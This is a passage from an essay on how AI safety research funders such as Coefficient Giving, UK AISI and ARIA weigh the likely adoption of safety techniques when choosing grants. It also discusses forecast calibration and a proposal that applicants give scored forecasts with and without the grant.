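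| Chance of use, outsiders' estimate | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| **Value, applicant's estimate** | 19.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| **Value, outsiders' estimate** | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The proofs are easily the best of the three projects by the applicants' estimates and the worst by the outsiders'. If the outsiders are right about the other two, the proofs rank first only when their chance of being used is above 21%. The funder doesn't have to decide whether that chance is 10% or 15%, because the proofs wouldn't rank first at either figure.

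The ranking changes because the outsiders disagree with some applicants much more than others. If the outsiders had halved all three adoption estimates, every value would have halved and the order would have stayed the same. Knowing that advocates are generally too optimistic helps a funder decide whether to spend money on research at all, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two advocates.

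The probes get only 40% in the third row because companies already have good reasons to build them. The words "in time" also matter because techniques in other fields have taken a long time to spread. A method with a 60% chance of eventual use may have only a 10% chance of use before the systems it was meant for appear.

### Problems with the formula

Research on a technique can be useful even if the technique never becomes standard. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes three ways a British programme on mathematical guarantees could have an effect. People could use the verified systems it produces, others could build on its tools after it ends, or its results could change what engineers and regulators think is possible.

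Training researchers is another benefit. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives the example of MATS, a training programme that reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Many might have done so anyway, since MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants and probably picks people who are already committed.

The funder should add such benefits to the calculation as a separate amount. If the grant for proofs would also train people whose later work is worth 3 units, its value based on the outsiders' estimate rises from 2.4 to 5.4, and it ranks first again. The funder should ask for evidence of those 3 units, because any applicant whose technique looks unlikely to spread can say that the work will be useful in some other way.

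A few large successes may also account for most of the value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations produced between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the sample. They concluded that many failed projects are not enough reason to condemn a research programme. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* makes a similar case, treating a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives as equal in expected value to saving 500 for certain.

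This is a good argument against rejecting every technique with a low chance of adoption, but it makes the adoption estimate more important. An advocate who says 5% when the true chance is 1% has overstated the value of the grant fivefold. The funder may never find out, because 20 independent grants have a 36% chance of producing no successes if each has a 5% chance of success, and an 82% chance if each has a 1% chance. Scherer and Harhoff also warn that even a large portfolio can't remove most of this variability. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sometimes favours lower-risk grants for that reason.

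Discounting every forecast can make some of them less accurate, though. In the company whose profits Mansfield examined, first forecasts tended to be too high for the less profitable innovations and too low for the most profitable ones, so halving them all would have increased the errors on the biggest successes.

A funder can also change the adoption rate it is trying to estimate. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that the organisation expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 and wants new projects to "build and advocate" better ways of monitoring models' written reasoning. Paying for advocacy should make uptake more likely, so the funder needs a forecast that assumes the grant is made.

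Applicants could instead give two probabilities that their technique will be used, one with the grant and one without. If a technique that already works has a 35% chance of use with the grant and a 20% chance without it, the grant adds 15 percentage points. A technique with a 90% chance either way would gain nothing from the grant.

### How funders say they weigh adoption

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The funder judges opportunities by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and asks whether there is a clear path to improving lives. That path could include adoption, but adoption is not a separate criterion. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements in which people write these assessments of possible projects and interview outside experts.

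Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. It said that real-world applications of interpretability "have so far been limited", listed work on useful, realistic tasks among its favourite topics, and asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. This is a sensible use of a technique's record, because the funder responded to poor uptake by changing what it asked for instead of abandoning the field.

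The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers adoption more directly. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. For actionability, applicants should explain how they will share their findings or apply them in practice, and consider the needs of industry or regulators. The guidance gives no weights for the criteria, and each partner in the fund may score applications differently. In the first round, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and supported 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants better explain how their research would have an effect.

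ARIA, a British research funding agency, has changed a programme partly because it revised its view of adoption. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeeper" systems with mathematical guarantees. Ammann reports that by May 2026 timely international agreement looked less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Faster AI progress was a separate reason to move £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that evaluators for a later cybersecurity funding call will consider applicants' interest in large-scale deployment and their ability to achieve it.

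Smaller funders can be more flexible. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says its grantmakers prefer a concrete account of how a project will reduce risk, but will support good projects with a vaguer one.

Some funders also score their own staff's predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 scored predictions about Open Philanthropy's grants, using the same Beta calculation as above for its intervals. Some of the predictions were close to forecasts of adoption, such as whether an animal welfare group would help secure more than 20 new corporate promises to stop using caged hens.

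The staff were fairly well calibrated overall, but events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. Their average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always predicting 50%. Prieto notes that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own, which may have made the results look better than they were. GiveWell, which funds global health work, has also reviewed 198 of its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Neither exercise tested whether applicants can predict the uptake of a safety technique.

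### Better evidence than an advocate's forecast

A funder should ask a technique's intended users whether they would use it and what would stop them. Mansfield reports that executives at 18 companies thought the share of research projects that succeeded economically would have risen by about half if marketing and production staff had made proper use of the results. The data are decades old, but they suggest that users should be involved before the research is finished.

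Companies' promises need checking, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had been inconsistent in keeping their voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft. An offer of engineers' time or access for a trial is better evidence than a letter of support, because it requires the company to give something up.

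AISI's fund is well placed to get such offers. Its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million announced for the first round. But a company may pay for research without intending to use the results.

Forecasters with no stake in a technique can provide a check on both the inventor and the user. Open Philanthropy paid for similar help in 2019, when it commissioned the 111 questions about AI progress described in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Forecasters on a public website won't know a company's private plans, so a funder should show them the users' answers before they forecast.

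Cost and fit with existing work are useful for predicting adoption because a funder can estimate them early. They help explain why companies took up linear probes and why developers seldom filled in the hardest parts of model cards. But they don't always determine what developers adopt. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a developer that shares a safety advocate's concerns but is in a hurry from one that acts under outside pressure. The first should choose whatever reduces risk most for its cost. The second may prefer measures that outsiders can easily understand and verify, even if others would reduce risk more.

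A legal requirement can outweigh a technique's cost, as it did for text watermarks in the EU. A funder can check whether a current or draft law requires something the technique provides, when the duty starts and what the penalties are. But legislators have to choose measures in advance, and companies may lobby to weaken them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If that is right, some of the money in a research portfolio might do more good if spent on helping regulators and outside evaluators get existing methods used than on developing new ones.

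Funders could also collect better forecasts from inventors. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. Application forms could prevent this by asking for a statement such as, "With this grant, there is a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2030, at least three of the five highest-revenue AI developers will use the method on every new model and delay the release of any model that fails. Without the grant, the chance is 15%."

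Someone other than the applicant or the grant officer should score the forecasts when they come due, including those from rejected applicants. If each of the 800 applicants to AISI's fund had made one forecast with a deadline and a probability, there would have been 800 to score, compared with the five in the table.
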